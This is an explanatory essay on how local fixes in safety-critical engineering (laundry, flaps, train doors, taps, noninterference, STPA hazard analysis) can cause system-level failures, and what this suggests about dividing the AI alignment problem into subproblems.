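# Local fixes and system-level failures: what safety-critical engineering can and cannot teach AI alignment

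## Local fixes, hazards and the question for AI alignment

A local fix removes a fault from one part of a larger system or adds a protection to that part. Engineers often make local fixes because they cannot redesign an aircraft or an operating system whenever something in it goes wrong. Some of these fixes work as intended and still make the whole system more dangerous. Safety engineers have spent decades working out how that happens in aircraft, chemical plants, spacecraft and software. The same question now arises in AI alignment, the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend, because alignment researchers also split a large problem into parts and work on the parts separately.

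### Components, interfaces and hazards

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one method of hazard analysis, defines a system as a set of things that work together towards some goal. The goal depends on who is looking. An airline sees an airport as a place to load and unload aircraft, while a shopkeeper in the terminal sees it as a source of customers, and the two would draw the system's boundary in different places.

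The things inside the boundary are components. A component can be any part that people design, test or change as a unit, such as a valve, a program, or a crew member with a written procedure. A requirement states what a component must do. An interface is what one component may assume about another. Engineers write down some of these assumptions, such as the format of a message or the voltage on a wire, but leave many unwritten.

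A loss is anything that people with a stake in the system cannot accept, such as a death, a wrecked vehicle or a leak of private data. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. When a nuclear plant releases radioactive material, the wind and the distance to the nearest town affect whether anybody dies, but the release is a hazard either way, and it is the part the plant's engineers can control. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts against listing "brake failure" as a hazard. Brake failure is one possible cause of a hazard, in this case a vehicle being too close to an obstacle, and an analyst who starts from that cause will tend to miss the others.

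A regression is something that worked before a change and fails after it. Software developers catch many regressions by rerunning their old tests after each change, but this can only catch regressions in behaviour that somebody thought to test.

### Reliability and safety

In an invented example, a hotel's basement laundry has a gas dryer, a wall fan that carries the dryer's fumes outside, and a smoke detector on the ceiling. After the fan worsens a small lint fire by drawing in air, the owner has an electrician connect the detector to the fan so that smoke stops the fan. The electrician tests the connection and it works. Some months later a towel scorches and the smoke stops the fan, but the dryer keeps burning gas until the end of its cycle, as described in its manual. Carbon monoxide fills the room and poisons the attendant.

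No component of the laundry failed in the engineering sense. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) defines failure as a component's inability to perform its intended function, as set by its requirements. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. The detector, the fan and the dryer were all reliable, and a better detector would only have stopped the fan more dependably. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, and one of her examples is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software shut down the descent engines too early.

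The electrician's plan was obviously a mistake, but this is more than a quarrel about words. The mistake wasn't in any component's specification, so no test of a component against its specification would have found it. The hazard was carbon monoxide in a room that people enter, and only somebody looking at the dryer and the fan together could have foreseen it.

A system can also be unreliable but safe. Some vehicles use air pressure to hold their brakes off, so the brakes engage if an air line breaks. A vehicle with a leaky line keeps stopping, but it is safe. Reliability and safety sometimes conflict. Strengthening a pressure tank makes it burst less often, but when it does burst, the higher pressure can do more damage. Safety constraints can also conflict with each other. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of automatic train doors, which must stay shut unless the train is stopped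 at a platform but must also open anywhere in an emergency. An engineer who tightened the first rule without considering the second would be making a dangerous local fix.

### Four routes from a fix to a system-level failure

A fix that succeeds locally can contribute to a failure of the whole system in at least four ways.

1. The missing interaction: the fix meets its requirement, but whoever wrote the requirement left out something that the rest of the system does.
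2. The broken assumption: the fix changes something that another component relied on.
3. The uneven fix: people apply the change in some places and not in others.
4. The new part: the fix adds a component that can itself fail, or act at the wrong time.

The laundry accident came from an interaction that nobody wrote down, which is that the dryer needs the fan. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that most losses involving software now have this general form. Software does not wear out, so it contributes to a loss by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that behaviour is unsafe. This happens when the developers had wrong or incomplete assumptions about the equipment it controls, or did not provide for some state of that equipment or its surroundings. Leveson supports the claim about most losses with her own 2012 book and a 1992 study, so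 it is better read as an experienced engineer's judgement than as a current measurement.

To illustrate the broken assumption, Leveson and Thomas borrow a case from Gregg Bartley and Barbara Lingberg of the US Federal Aviation Administration. A controller on an aircraft sends a yes-or-no signal, "flaps extended", to several other functions. (Flaps are movable surfaces on the wing that pilots extend for take-off and landing.) The signal could mean that the flaps have left their "up" position, or that they have reached the first extended position, which takes a further five to ten seconds. It could also describe the pilot's lever, which moves even if the hydraulics fail and the flaps stay where they are. The document that defines the interface lists the signal's format and timing. If the flap engineers solve a late problem by computing the signal from the lever, neither changes, so the document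 stays the same and nobody alerts the engineers whose functions use the signal. Bartley and Lingberg conclude that these engineers are the people competent to judge such a change.

The laundry example also shows how a fix applied unevenly can do harm. After the accident, the owner fits the basement dryer with a cut-out that stops the burner whenever the fan stops, but leaves an older dryer on the third floor unchanged. Staff who work in both rooms get used to the cut-out and stop checking the fan upstairs, which makes the third-floor dryer more dangerous than before. Programmers create a simpler version of this problem when they correct one copy of a duplicated rule but overlook the other, so that two parts of the program disagree.

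Protections usually add new parts, which are a common source of trouble. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after touchdown but are dangerous in the air, so designers add software that blocks them until there are signs of a landing, such as weight on the wheels and how fast the wheels are spinning. Leveson and Thomas describe a landing on a very wet runway where the wheels slid on the water. The signs never appeared, so the pilots could not use the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end. Passive protections rely on a physical principle, like the brakes that close when the air escapes. Active protections are riskier because they have to detect a dangerous state and correct it in time. But passive protections restrict the design, and engineers cannot always find one. Boeing's changes to the flight controls of the 737 MAX added an active protection.

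Many accidents follow several of these routes at once. In Washington state, a car rental company installed an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Rental cars that crossed the water by ferry with their engines off then could not drive away on the other side. The device was a new part that acted at the wrong time, and its requirement also missed an interaction, because it took no account of ferries. An accident can therefore have more than one cause, and each route it follows indicates a check that might have caught the problem: a wider requirement, notice to the users of a signal, a list of every place that needs the change, or an analysis of the safeguard itself.

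### How researchers divide the alignment problem

Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, describe the goal of alignment research as AI that acts as people intend and respects what they value, and they note that no definition is universally accepted. Researchers commonly divide the work into four subproblems. The first is choosing what the system should aim at. The second is training that aim into it, often by having people compare the system's answers and training it towards the ones they prefer. The third is checking the result through safety tests, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and study of the network's internal workings. The fourth is keeping the behaviour robust in situations unlike those in training. Ji and colleagues add governance, meaning the rules and institutions around all this. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety (2025)* summarises an older division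 into outer alignment, the match between human values and the training objective, and inner alignment, the match between the training objective and what the system pursues.

Can researchers solve each of these subproblems separately and then combine the solutions? If so, teams can work in parallel, and progress on any subproblem is progress on the whole. Otherwise, a technique that passes its own test may undo what another team achieved.

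Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, doubts one version of the hopeful answer, the "simple thesis" that engineers can first solve the technical problem of giving a system values and society can decide later which values to give it. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying to maximise a numerical reward, which suits moral theories that tell people to maximise some good. It suits rights much less well, because a right forbids certain acts however much good they would do. Gabriel suggests that the training method may therefore narrow the choice of values before anybody makes it. Some later methods train systems on written principles, which at least lets developers state a prohibition directly. Whether training makes the system follow it as a prohibition remains an empirical question.

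The subproblems are also hard to separate in practice. Suppose a chatbot trained to be helpful and harmless gives a harmful answer. If its raters rewarded helpfulness so strongly that such an answer would have scored well in training, the training target was at fault. If the answer would have scored badly, the target was fine and the system learned something else from it. Ji and colleagues point out that the two can be hard to tell apart in a given case, which makes it hard to know which subproblem a fix should address. Their own scheme links the areas in a cycle, in which training produces a system and the results of checking it are used to revise the requirements for the next round of training.

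Other researchers object to the usual division of the alignment problem. Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, argues that splitting it into inner and outer alignment makes the task harder, because it requires a training objective that captures what people want almost perfectly and then a system that cares about nothing else. In Turner's view, the objective need not directly reflect what people want. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) instead merges the subproblems of choosing a target and keeping behaviour robust. It defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that a system learns from, counts the training data as part of that proxy, and proposes treating alignment as the single question of whether success on the proxy carries over to the true objective.

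Even if every subproblem is solved for one system, a group of such systems may still cause harm. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that alignment does not generally compose, so individually aligned systems can form a harmful collective, though he accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper about groups of AI agents, reports that outcomes changed greatly when individually constrained agents took their turns in a different order. Combining aligned systems is different from combining solved subproblems within one system, so a failure in one case is only indirect evidence about the other.

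Some developers hope to rely on redundancy, or "defence in depth", which means using several protections that should each be enough alone. Dung and Mai (2025) set out the arithmetic in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. A single technique that fails one time in a hundred leaves a risk of 0.01. If ten techniques each fail one time in ten, independently, the probability that they all fail together is 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion. If the ten always fail in the same conditions, the risk is 0.1, ten times that of the single technique. If they are independent except for one condition that defeats them all and arises one time in a hundred, the total risk is about 0.01, and an eleventh technique with the same weakness would not reduce it. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven ways of failing and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many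 of them, with notable variation. They reasoned from how the techniques work and did not measure failures, so their result does not provide the probabilities needed to calculate the risk.

### Kinds of evidence

Engineers can work out in theory the conditions under which separate solutions combine to solve the whole problem. For example, the weight of a machine is the sum of the weights of its pieces, because each piece weighs the same on the scale as in the machine. But engineers cannot determine from theory alone whether a particular aircraft or neural network meets such conditions.

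Accident investigators follow one sequence of events closely enough to show how a change in one place led to harm in another. But they write their reports only after something has gone wrong, so the reports can't show how often changes cause harm. Leveson's 2026 paper observes that accidents usually follow some change in the system or its surroundings, but every accident could follow a change even if 999 in 1,000 changes did no harm. Estimating the rate requires observational studies, which follow large numbers of changes, such as software corrections, and count how many led to new faults. However, programmers correct fragile code more often than sound code, so a high rate of new faults may reflect the code more than the act of correcting it.

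Experiments can separate the two. A researcher gives one copy of a trained network further training (fine-tuning) to change a single behaviour, leaves another copy unchanged, and compares them on everything else. With enough repetitions to rule out chance, the difference between the copies is the effect of the training. That result applies to those networks and that training data, and a company's much larger model, after many rounds of training for different purposes, may respond differently.

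## When solving the parts solves the whole

Solutions to the parts of a system combine without trouble when the parts do not affect each other. Few real systems meet that condition exactly, so the useful theories cover systems that come close and give engineers ways to check how close they are.

### Weak links between parts

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) illustrates the idea with a building. Its outer walls let no heat through, its inner walls insulate each room well, and thin partitions divide the rooms into cubicles. At first the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. After a few hours the cubicles in each room have almost the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

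An engineer can write this system as a table with a row and a column for every cubicle. Each entry is the rate of heat flow between two cubicles per degree of temperature difference. If cubicles in the same room are listed together, the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal. Simon calls the system nearly decomposable because every entry outside the blocks is zero or smaller than some small number ε. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, the other parts affect it only through a total or an average, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the building as its temperature evens out.

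The other rooms therefore matter more when a hazard develops slowly. Someone can stop a cubicle overheating this afternoon without considering them, but has to take them into account to keep a medicine cupboard cool for a month.

Simon also showed how much work solving parts separately can save. Suppose a safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief needs about five hundred. The clicks help only because the correct setting of one dial does not depend on the others. If turning the third dial changed the correct setting of the seventh, a thief who had already set the seventh would have to find its setting again after turning the third.

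Simon acknowledged that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all imaginable systems, but he thought them common in nature because complicated things form faster from parts that are stable by themselves. He compared two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts and whose phones keep ringing. One builds stable groups of ten parts, and the other has to start again after every call. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred each time a part is added, the first works about 4,000 times as fast. Simon also admitted that these systems may seem common because people fail to notice or understand the ones that lack this structure. His own examples had exceptions. Most industries in an economy deal mainly with a few others, but household consumption is strongly linked to nearly all of them. A later section considers whether trained neural networks have weakly linked parts.

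### Hiding decisions inside modules

Programmers can choose how to divide a program into parts, and in 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas gave them a rule for doing it. They should list the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and hide each one inside its own module, a separately written piece of the program. His example was a program that makes an index by taking lines of text, producing every rotation of the words in each line, and sorting the results. In the obvious design, each step has its own module and every module works directly on the stored text, so a programmer who changes how the text is stored has to rewrite all of them. In Parnas's alternative, only one module handles the storage and the others get characters by calling its functions, so only that module has to change.

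This kind of hiding can also conceal a hazard, as with the "flaps extended" signal described earlier. Parnas's rule protects other modules only if the interface specifies everything they rely on, including what a signal means.

### Adjustments and requirements

In *Introduction to Axiomatic Design*, the mechanical engineer Nam Suh (1996) approaches the same problem by starting from what a product has to do. He asks the designer to list the functional requirements, then the design parameters, which are the things the designer can set. A design matrix connects the two lists, with a row for each requirement and a column for each parameter. Each entry is the amount by which that parameter changes that requirement.

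A tap with two handles makes a small example. Hot water arrives at 60°C and cold at 10°C, and each handle is letting through 5 litres a minute, which gives 10 litres at 35°C. Somebody now wants 12 litres at the same temperature. Adding 2 litres of hot water meets the flow target, but the temperature rises to (7 × 60 + 5 × 10) / 12, or about 39°C. From the starting point the matrix looks like this:

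| | One more litre of hot | One more litre of cold |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | +1 litre | +1 litre |
| Temperature | +2.3°C | −2.3°C |

Every entry is nonzero, so using either handle to correct one requirement disturbs the other. Suh calls a design like this coupled. An ideal single-lever mixer separates the requirements. Lifting the lever sets the total flow, and moving it sideways sets the share of hot water. Half hot and half cold gives 35°C at any flow, so the user can lift the lever to 12 litres without changing the temperature. Only the diagonal entries of this matrix are nonzero, and Suh calls the design uncoupled.

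Suh also accepts a triangular matrix, in which all the entries on one side of the diagonal are zero. An electric shower is an example. Its valve changes both the flow and the temperature, because the heater has less time to warm faster water. The heater's power setting changes only the temperature. Somebody who sets the valve and then the power gets both right, but in the opposite order, setting the valve changes the temperature again.

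Suh's rule is to keep a product's functions independent, and those functions need not correspond to its physical pieces. A drinks can has about twelve requirements, such as holding pressure, surviving a fall and stacking, but only three pieces. According to an engineer who had improved the can, the design satisfies Suh's rule through features such as wall thickness and the curve of the base. Conversely, two separate machines can share a function, as the dryer and the fan did in the laundry.

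Real taps don't separate temperature from flow as cleanly as the textbook one. Foley, Puik and Cochran (2017), in *The Faucet Reloaded*, trace the example to Gunnar Sohlenius, who devised it in the early 1990s to explain Suh's rule, and report measurements from Foley's home in Iceland. With the lever of his kitchen tap at the middle temperature, the water came out at 30.5°C at low flow, 37.4°C at medium flow and 41.0°C at full flow. Icelandic hot water is about 72°C and arrives at roughly twice the pressure of the cold, so the two don't mix in the same proportions at every opening. When the dishwasher started, the temperature jumped from 37°C to about 51°C. The tap's matrix had no column for the dishwasher, and a matrix can only rule out effects between the things included in it.

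A thermostatic mixer in Foley's bathroom came much closer to the ideal, with averages of 44.8, 44.5 and 44.4°C as the flow rose, and it stayed near 44°C when somebody flushed the toilet. At low flow, single readings still varied widely, with a standard deviation of nearly 8 degrees. The mixer contains an element that reacts to the temperature and adjusts the mix, so temperature stays independent of flow only as long as that element works. Foley and colleagues also doubt that most people need an exact flow. If any flow above a minimum will do, only the temperature has to hit a target, and two handles are enough for that. Loosening one requirement can remove the coupling without changing the hardware.

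### Two teams that take turns

People who work separately can sometimes meet coupled requirements. The following model is an invented illustration. Team X controls a quantity x and has to achieve x + a·y = p. Team Y controls y and has to achieve b·x + y = q. Here a measures how much y affects Team X's requirement, and b measures how much x affects Team Y's. The teams take turns, and each changes only its own quantity until its own requirement holds exactly.

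Suppose y is wrong by an amount e. Team X compensates by setting x wrong by −a·e. Team Y then compensates for that by setting y wrong by −b × (−a·e), which is a·b·e. Each round multiplies the error by a·b, so the error shrinks if the absolute value of a·b is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

In both cases below, the correct answer is x = 10 and y = 10, and y starts at 9. The weak case has a = 0.5, b = 0.4, p = 15 and q = 14, so a·b = 0.2. The strong case has a = 1.5, b = 0.8, p = 25 and q = 18, so a·b = 1.2.

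| Round | Weak: x | Weak: y | Strong: x | Strong: y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 9.8 | 11.5 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 10.1 | 9.96 | 11.8 | 8.56 |
| 3 | 10.02 | 9.992 | 12.16 | 8.272 |

At the end of each turn in the strong case, the team that has just moved can truthfully report that it has met its requirement. The problem shows up only when someone checks both requirements together. Team X needs the total to be 25, but it is 24.7 after team Y's first turn and about 24.57 after Y's third.

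The tap fits this model exactly. One person controls the hot handle and adjusts it to get a total flow of 12 litres. Another controls the cold handle and adjusts it to get 35°C, which requires equal amounts of hot and cold. So a = 1, b = −1, and a·b = −1, on the border between the two cases. Starting from 5 litres each, the first person raises the hot to 7. The second restores the temperature by raising the cold to 7, which makes 14 litres in total. The first then cuts the hot to 5, and the second cuts the cold to 5. They are back where they started, and they will repeat this cycle without reaching the solution of 6 litres each.

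The remedy depends on the values of a and b. The two people at the tap will settle on the answer if each corrects only half the error at a time. Half-steps do not work in the strong case, but swapping requirements between teams X and Y does, because each round then multiplies the error by 1/(a·b), or about 0.83. If a or b is zero, the matrix is triangular and one round in the right order is enough. Larger groups have no such simple exchange, and real systems are rarely linear.

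Two teams that take turns training the same AI model, one to make its answers more useful and the other to make it refuse dangerous requests, could be in either case. They could estimate a and b by recording how much each round of training changes the other team's score, but a team that records only its own score can't estimate either number.

### Proofs that depend on each other

Software engineers often want to show that something never happens, which a table of measured responses cannot do. Assume-guarantee reasoning lets them prove this one component at a time. *Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) describes how an engineer proves that component A has property p if its surroundings have property q, and that component B has property q if its surroundings have property p. Once connected, A and B become each other's surroundings, so the pair has both properties "under various technical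 conditions".

Those conditions matter because the argument is circular, though circularity is sometimes harmless. Suppose two programs each hold a number that starts at zero, and every second each program copies the number the other held a second earlier. Each number stays at zero as long as the other does. The proof is sound because each step depends only on an earlier one, back to the start, when both numbers were zero. Now suppose two clerks have each promised to send a form as soon as the other's form arrives. Neither form is ever sent, even though both promises are honest. The circular argument fails here because two guarantees that something will eventually happen cannot each depend on the other.

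Rushby also notes that, in practice, if different people develop A and B for general use without knowing about each other's work, the assumptions of one will match the guarantees of the other only through luck or foresight. He suggests that, while the design is still abstract, developers work out the weakest assumptions under which a component still does its job.

His example is a self-checking pair, a common protection against random hardware faults. Two identical processors do the same calculation on the same input, and a checker shuts the pair down if their results differ. The known weakness is that both processors might fail in the same way. A program searched for other ways the pair could give a wrong answer, and the engineer added an assumption to exclude each one until the program found no more. One of these failures required no faulty processor. The wiring that distributes the input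 could deliver two different wrong numbers that happen to give the same result. If the processors square their input and the correct input is 2, the wrong inputs 3 and −3 both give 9, and the checker accepts 9. Sending the inputs to the checker along with the results fixes this. Rushby notes that engineers usually analyse such designs with a simple stand-in for the calculation, such as x + 1, which would have hidden the problem because adding one to two different numbers never gives the same result.

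### Properties that do not survive connection

A system can lack some properties that all its components have, even when nobody has made a false assumption. Noninterference is the best-known case. It requires that the actions of people with access to secrets not affect what other people see. For systems that behave partly at random, researchers often use a version in which anything an outsider sees must be possible under any secret activity.

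McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, asked whether security properties survive when two secure systems are connected. A simplified version of a standard example shows how they can fail. Office A receives secret reports and exchanges secret messages with other offices. Each evening it publicly posts whether the number of secret items it received and sent that day was odd or even. An outsider learns nothing from this, because the staff also send a random number of dummy messages. Office B does the same. Then the two offices start sending all their messages to each other. One day A receives 3 reports, sends 4 messages to B and receives 2 from B, so it has handled 9 items and posts "odd". B has handled only those 6 messages and posts "even". Both offices counted the same 6 messages, so the notices differ only because of the reports, and the outsider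 can tell that A received an odd number of them.

The leak requires messages in both directions. If B's messages went to a third office, B's random number would appear in B's count but not in A's, and comparing the counts would reveal nothing. This agrees with Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), who proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition when there is no feedback. They also gave a way to connect systems with feedback while preserving noninterference.

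McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, explains why ordinary proof methods do not cover these properties. A trace is the complete record of one run of a system. An engineer can check a property such as "the voltage never exceeds five volts" against each trace separately, and general theorems about composition apply to properties of that type. But whether an outsider can learn a secret depends on which other traces were possible, so it cannot be determined from a single trace.

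Making a system more predictable can therefore make it less secure. McLean considers a system that might do anything at all, which is secure because an outsider's observations never rule anything out. If we remove behaviours until the public output always repeats the last secret input, the secure system already allowed every run that remains, yet the new system leaks everything. Office A would have the same problem on a smaller scale if a manager fixed the number of dummy messages at four a day.

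Researchers have found stricter properties that do carry over. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, presented restrictiveness, and McLean recommends separability, under which any secret activity is compatible with any public activity. Separability is simple and strong, but it forbids public events from influencing secret ones, so a system with this property could not, for instance, record public events in an audit file and send the file out on a secret channel. McLean also shows that a property called noninference survives feedback, but he considers it too weak in general because secret inputs can still influence what the public sees.

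Several practical program checkers, including Jif and the SPARK Examiner, enforce the same security condition. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld showed that two programs can each satisfy this condition and still form an insecure system when they run side by side and share the processor fairly.

Some aims in AI alignment have the same logical form. One is that a model should behave the same way whether or not anybody is watching. This is a claim about pairs of runs, so no single transcript can confirm it. McLean's theorems remove any general reason to expect a property of this kind to hold for a combination because it holds for each part, though they do not apply directly to such a model.

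### Conditions for handling hazards separately

Rushby observes that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft and engines but not the components inside them, because it has to consider how the components behave together in a particular aircraft. Components can interact unexpectedly through a pathway nobody anticipated or through unexpected behaviour along a known one. In older aircraft, the autopilot had its own computers, so a faulty autopilot could send bad data to the flight management system but could not stop that system from calculating. Modern aircraft run many functions on shared computers, and engineers restore the isolation by partitioning. Software keeps each program out of the others' memory and limits its processor time, and extra network components limit when each program may transmit.

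Partitioning deals with hidden pathways between programs, but not with those outside the computers, such as the air that the dryer and the fan shared. It also cannot ensure most safety properties by itself, because they depend on what the programs calculate and send each other through the permitted channels. Designers sometimes add a monitor that shuts a component down when it breaks a safety rule. This turns a malfunction into a loss of function, which helps only if the rest of the system can cope with the loss.

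Engineers can reasonably handle a hazard part by part when they can show all of the following:

1. They know every pathway by which the parts affect each other, including shared power, shared air, and staff who work with several parts. Partitioning can supply this knowledge for software.
2. The hazard divides into limits that each part can keep by itself. If a room can safely take 30 units of fumes an hour and holds three machines, a limit of 10 units each is enough, and each manufacturer can test its own machine. The division fails if one machine can also slow the ventilation.
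3. The remaining cross-effects are small over the time the hazard takes to develop, or they run in one direction and people make adjustments in the right order.
4. Each part's assumptions about the others are written down, somebody has checked them against what the others do, and any circle of assumptions has a sound starting point.
5. The hazard would show up in the record of a single run. If it concerns what might have happened otherwise, as a leak of information does, the engineers need a property that somebody has proved to survive the way they connect the parts.

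A change to any part can break a condition that held before. For example, a new machine in the room uses some of the 30 units even if it passes its own test.

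## System-theoretic accident models and how they have been tested

Engineers can check a pathway between two parts of a system only after somebody has thought of it. They look for such pathways through hazard analysis, a structured search for ways a system could cause a loss. What they find depends partly on their accident model, their general idea of how accidents happen. The older methods fit a model in which accidents start with something breaking. Nancy Leveson, who drew the distinction between safety and reliability described earlier, has developed a model in which many accidents start with poor control of parts that work. Other researchers have begun to test the methods based on it.

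### Chains of events and independent barriers

Most accident models describe an accident as a chain of events, each necessary for the next. For example, a tyre bursts, the driver loses control, and the car hits a tree. Someone using such a model tries to prevent accidents by removing one of the events or adding a barrier between two of them.

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts from an unwanted event and works backwards through its possible causes, joining them with "and" or "or", until only basic events such as a broken switch remain. The analyst can then find the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the accident. If a train door opens while the train is moving, one such combination might be a false "open" command together with a broken lock.

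Failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the components, asks how each could fail, and follows the effects upwards to the whole system. Many analysts also score each failure. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) does this for a system that brakes a car automatically before a collision, rating severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5 and multiplying the three. A failure to switch from automatic to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. An attacker posing as one of the car's measuring devices scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, the same as a harmless fault that happens all the time and is moderately hard to detect. Sulaman and colleagues acknowledge that the score can mislead.

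Probability calculations based on event chains often assume that barriers fail independently. Suppose a train's software refuses to open the doors above walking pace, and a lock holds them shut at the same speeds. Each protection fails on one in 1,000 occasions when something would otherwise open the doors of a moving train. Both fail on one in a million such occasions only if the lock is no more likely to fail when the software has already failed.

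Now suppose both barriers get the train's speed from the same sensor, and half of each barrier's failures happen because the sensor wrongly reads zero. The sensor then makes both barriers fail together once in 2,000 demands, 500 times as often as the first calculation predicted. The makers of the software and the lock could each run 100,000 tests, confirm the figure of one in 1,000, and miss the problem because neither would test the two barriers together.

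Analysts can include a shared sensor in a fault tree, but some shared causes are not components. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson discusses a risk assessment of an offshore oil platform that treated failures of the foundation, the supporting structure and the deck as separate starting points for an accident. A tight budget could lead to poor materials in all three.

She also describes a US Air Force system with two relief valves, the second a backup in case the first stuck. An operator commanded the first valve to open, and its indicator lights came on. The designers had wired the lights to show only that power had reached the valve, which had not opened. The operator therefore saw no reason to use the second valve, and there was an explosion. An earlier risk assessment had correctly given a low probability to both valves failing together, but in this accident only the first valve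 failed, and nobody tried to open the second.

An analyst also has to choose how to link the events in a chain. Before an airliner crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the pilot asked to approach via the Rozo beacon and then typed R, which selected a different beacon. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) lists seven explanations that connect these two undisputed events, from the pilots' haste to the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. An analyst who picks one as the cause will probably overlook the remedies that the others suggest.

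### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to produce accidents of this kind. He classified systems by their interactive complexity and how tightly coupled they are. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the operators did not expect or cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly, or in so fixed an order, that nobody can pause to work out what is happening. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand how its parts affect each other. A university has many unexpected interactions, but they unfold slowly enough for people to sort them out.

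Perrow thought that nuclear plants have both features. He argued that in such a system, small faults will eventually combine into a large accident, however well people run it. He called these accidents normal because they result from the system's design, though he accepted that they might be rare. Operators need freedom to use their judgement when something unexpected happens, but tight coupling calls for drilled responses fixed in advance, and Perrow doubted that one organisation could provide both.

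The argument applies to safeguards too, because a new safety device adds connections through which accidents can start. Leveson cites the flight tests of an experimental NASA aircraft that carried two versions of its control system. Every software problem found in those tests came from the extra software that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly. This single case can't show that redundancy usually does more harm than good, because the control software never failed and the backup therefore had no chance to be useful.

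Perrow's theory is hard to test because there is no agreed scale for complexity or coupling. An analyst who already knows that a plant had an accident can easily decide that the plant was complex and tightly coupled. Perrow concluded that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power. Leveson adopted his term "system accident" for accidents that arise from interactions, but she treats these interactions as something engineers can find and control.

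### Safety as a control problem

The basic unit of Leveson's model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), is the safety constraint, a rule that the system must meet to keep people safe. An accident happens when the design, the operators or the organisation do not enforce a constraint, and a broken part is only one possible reason for that. In a chemical reactor in England, for example, cooling water had to be flowing whenever catalyst entered. The software broke this constraint while working as specified, which meant leaving every control unchanged when a fault occurred anywhere in the plant.

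People and machines enforce constraints through a control structure, which is a set of controllers arranged in levels. A controller gives commands to something below it and receives information about the result, so a thermostat, a pilot, an airline's management and a regulator can all be controllers. At the upper levels, the commands are laws, budgets and procedures, and the information comes from test results, incident reports or accidents. Leveson draws one structure for a system's development and another for its operation, and links them because an airline, for example, needs to know what an aircraft's designers assumed about how its pilots would fly it. Delays can weaken control at any level, as when regulators need years to revise a standard for a product that changes every few months.

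Every controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process it controls, a way to observe that process, and a model of it. This process model contains the current state of the process and how it can change. A thermostat's model may hold one or two variables. A pilot's model is mental, and a pilot who supervises an autopilot also needs a model of what the autopilot is doing. Controllers keep their models accurate through feedback. The operator of the two relief valves had the right goal and a working backup, but the lights gave false feedback, so the operator believed a shut valve was open.

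Control can also weaken gradually. Workers shorten a procedure to save time, or managers postpone maintenance to save money, and each decision looks reasonable to the person who makes it. Leveson gives this explanation for the 1984 disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, where several safeguards were out of operation at once. A calculation that treated those safeguards as independent would have made the accident look extremely unlikely.

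### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method Leveson built on STAMP. Her handbook with John Thomas divides it into four steps. A hypothetical driverless train carrying passengers between airport terminals can illustrate them.

The analyst begins by deciding which losses to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. Here the loss is the death or injury of a passenger. One hazard is an open door on a moving train, and another is passengers trapped in a stopped train that is filling with smoke. Each hazard gives a constraint, and the two constraints conflict, as in the earlier example of automatic train doors.

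The second step is to draw the control structure. A software door controller sends "open" and "close" commands to the door motors and receives the position of the doors, the speed of the train and the signal from the smoke alarm. At the level above, a person in a control room can order an evacuation and see the train's position and speed on a screen.

In the third step, the analyst takes each command and asks when it would be unsafe. STPA distinguishes four kinds of unsafe control action. The analyst might fill in a table like this for the "open" command:

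| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that is needed | The train has stopped in a tunnel with smoke on board, and the doors stay shut |
| The controller gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances | The doors open while the train is moving |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | During an evacuation, the doors open before the control room has stopped trains on the next track |
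| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The motors stop when the gap is 40 centimetres wide, and a passenger in a wheelchair cannot get out |

The fourth step is to work out how each of these could come about. Suppose the smoke alarm makes the train's power system cut the current, as its designers intended, and the speed sensor runs on the same supply. The door controller is specified to keep using the last reading if the sensor stops reporting, so that a brief interruption does no harm. The train coasts to a stop in the tunnel, but the controller's process model still has it moving at 12 kilometres an hour, the last reading. The controller therefore keeps the doors shut, even though every component has done what its specification requires.

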